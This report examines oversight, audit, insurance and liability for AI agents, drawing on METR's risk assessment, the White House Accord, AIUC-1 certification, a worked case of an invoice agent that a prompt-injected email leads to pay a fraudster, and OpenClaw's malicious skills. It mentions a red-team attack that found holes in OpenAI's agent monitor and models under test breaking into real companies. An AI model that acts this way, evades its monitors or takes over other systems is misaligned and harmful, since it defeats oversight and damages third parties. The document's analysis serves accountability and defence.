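METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk of misaligned behaviour by agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected live systems, but Bot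 Mutiny notes that METR has not verified this.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines they agreed to.

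By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and none of the five deadlines is for publishing a result. The companies also set their own minimum standards, so an auditor might confirm that a company follows its rules without judging whether the rules are good enough. The pledges could later become legally binding, since the White House was considering turning the accord into regulation when the companies signed it, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety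 Promises*.

The accord covers agents only indirectly. Its commitments refer to models, but one purpose of the controls is to ensure that models do not "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A model can reach other systems only through a scaffold, so an auditor checking for such access would have to examine tools, permissions and network connections. The controls should prevent incidents like those in which models under test broke into real companies. The published commitments do not mention approval gates or stop buttons.

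The accord also does not cover most agent developers. Microsoft and Amazon both publish principles for agents, but neither is among the six signatories. The invoice agent's developer has made no commitment under the accord, even if the agent is built on a signatory's model.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which it has presented as part of meeting its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz considers the four good choices but argues that the arrangement falls short of an earlier pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees. Anthropic has gone further by letting six METR employees work in its offices and use its internal tools, although it can still require redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*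 (2026).

### Certificates and insurance for agents

A small agent developer will not host a team of evaluators, but it can pay for certification. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) wrote the AIUC-1 standard specifically for AI agents. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Certification combines a review of the developer's controls with technical tests of the agent, and the developer must repeat the tests during the year to keep the certificate. AIUC-1 therefore meets the needs of a buyer of the invoice agent better than SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 42001 does.

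AIUC has a commercial interest in the standard because it also arranges insurance for agents. This could improve the standard, since an insurer that has to pay for failures wants tests that predict them. But a company that profits from each certified customer also has a reason to keep the requirements easy. A buyer should find out who ran the tests, who would pay a claim, and whether AIUC earns anything when an agent fails certification.

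Many of those who recommend audits would likewise benefit from greater demand for them. Two contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for AIUC, and others work for METR, Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions. Their experience also makes the proposal more practical.

Brundage and colleagues expect audits to give insurers the data they need to set prices, and note that some insurers now exclude harm from AI altogether. Agents are hard to insure partly because many can fail at once. If 1,000 firms use the same invoice agent and a single flaw lets a thief take each firm's daily limit of 10,000 euros, an insurer covering all of them faces claims of 10 million euros in one day. Clerks at 1,000 firms would be unlikely to make the same mistake on the same day. The daily limit lets the insurer calculate the most it could lose in a day, so an insurer might insist on one even if no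 law requires it.

An insurance policy also pays only for the losses it lists. One that covers damage from a security breach might not cover a payment the agent made with a valid credential, so the firm should settle this before buying.

### If the invoice agent pays a fraudster

Suppose the agent receives the email with the new bank account and pays 1,840 euros into it, and the money is gone by Monday. The firm normally still owes the printing company the full amount, because paying a stranger does not settle the debt. The firm therefore bears the loss first and must then find somebody to recover it from.

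A company can't blame its agent, which has no money and no legal standing. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information that its website's chatbot had given a customer, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A court might well hold a company responsible for its agent's payments too.

Whether another party has to compensate the firm depends on what went wrong:

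| Party | What would strengthen a claim against it | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | It promised resistance to this kind of email or concealed a flaw it knew about | Its test records and contract |
| Agent developer | It advertised a supplier list that the scaffold did not enforce | The scaffold's code and log |
| Deployer (the firm) | It switched off the list, or the clerk approved the new account without phoning | The history of settings and approvals |
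| Tool provider (the bank) | Its interface accepted an account that it had agreed to refuse | The bank's own records |

The firm's claim against the model developer is usually the weakest. The firm may have no contract with that developer, and model developers have said publicly that their models can be vulnerable to prompt injection. An agent developer that connects such a model to a payment tool therefore knows that it needs other safeguards.

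Under EU law, banks must also normally refund payments that a customer did not authorise. A firm that gave its agent a valid credential will find it hard to argue that the agent's payment was unauthorised, and business customers can agree to weaker protection than consumers get. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have also had to compare the payee's name with the account number before a transfer. The thief's account is probably not in the printing company's name, so the bank should return a warning. The agent developer is mainly at fault if the scaffold discards the warning and pays anyway, while the firm is mainly at fault if the scaffold shows the warning to the clerk, who clicks "continue".

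New EU rules on product liability, which countries must apply from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. They will not cover the firm's loss, because they compensate people for harm such as injury or damaged property, not businesses for lost money. The firm's claim against the agent developer would therefore depend largely on their contract, which may limit compensation to a year's fees. Under that limit, if the firm pays 100 euros a month, it could recover at most 1,200 of the 1,840 euros. After ten payments of 1,840 euros, it would have lost 18,400 euros and could still recover at most 1,200.

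It seems fairest for the loss to fall on the party that could have prevented it most cheaply. Unless the firm removed the block, that is usually the agent developer, who can block transfers to new account numbers for every customer at once. Shavit and colleagues proposed settling each party's duties before an accident. The firm and the developer could do this by agreeing in their contract that the developer pays for any transfer to an unlisted account, and the firm for any transfer to an account its clerk approved. An audit would then also be useful after an accident, because it would show which settings the developer had delivered.

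A claim against the auditor is less likely to succeed. Audit firms usually limit who may rely on their reports, so a customer that reads a favourable report may have no claim if the report is wrong.

### OpenClaw and the missing deployer

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first released in November 2025 under another name. Unlike the invoice agent, it has no developer with an office and no customer with a contract. People install it on their own computers and send it requests through chat apps such as WhatsApp. It can run commands, read files and browse the web, using whichever model the user connects. Steinberger joined OpenAI in February 2026 and announced that a foundation would look after the project.

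An auditor would have an unusual advantage, because anyone can read OpenClaw's code. The difficulty is deciding which agent to audit. Users add "skills", which are packages of instructions and code, often by strangers, and they choose the permissions themselves. With only 20 optional skills and 5 models, the number of possible combinations is

2^20 × 5 = 5,242,880.

An auditor could examine the standard release and publish a hash of it, so users could check that they had installed the same code. The audit would no longer apply once a user added a skill or removed an approval gate. Added skills are a realistic danger, because early in 2026 security researchers found hundreds of malicious ones in OpenClaw's public directory.

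There is also no clear duty on anyone to pay for the audit or act on it. Brundage and colleagues designed their framework for companies that develop frontier AI with unpublished weights, not for volunteer projects like OpenClaw, which users can run with a model whose weights are public. The new EU product liability rules exclude free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and OpenClaw's licence disclaims liability. A user whose OpenClaw agent pays a thief will probably bear the loss. If the agent damages a stranger's system, the stranger may be unable to find out whose agent it was.

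Responsibility is clearer when a business is involved. A company that sells a hosted version of OpenClaw chooses the settings and can answer for them. An employer becomes a deployer, perhaps without knowing it, when a clerk installs OpenClaw on a work laptop. The employer can forbid the installation or supply a restricted version. The operators of the skills directory can scan what they distribute and remove malicious packages.

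For private users, enforceable safeguards are best placed in the tools. A bank can't know how each of several million OpenClaw users has set up the agent, but it can offer agents a separate credential with a low daily limit and a list of approved payees. An auditor could test that credential once, using a script in place of the agent, and the result would hold for every OpenClaw user whose agent had no other way into the account. Many users will instead give the agent their ordinary banking password, and the bank may then be unable to tell the agent from its owner.
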